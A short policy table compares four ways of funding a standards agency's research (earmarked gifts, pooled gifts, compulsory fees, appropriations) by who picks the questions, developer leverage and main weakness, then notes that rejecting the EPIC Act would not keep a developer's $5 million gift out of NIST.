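| Design | Who chooses the questions | What one unhappy developer can do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earmarked gift | Donor and foundation | Withhold its next gift | Shifts work towards the donor's subject |
| Pooled gifts without earmarks | Agency or foundation | Leave the pool | May raise much less, and donors may share interests |
| Compulsory fees | Congress and the agency | Lobby when Congress renews the fee | Needs a new law, and ties the agency to the industry's income |
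| Appropriations | Congress and the administration | Lobby every year | Slow, and open to political pressure |

The Commerce Department can already accept a conditional gift if the Secretary approves, so rejecting the EPIC Act would not keep the developer's $5 million out of NIST.
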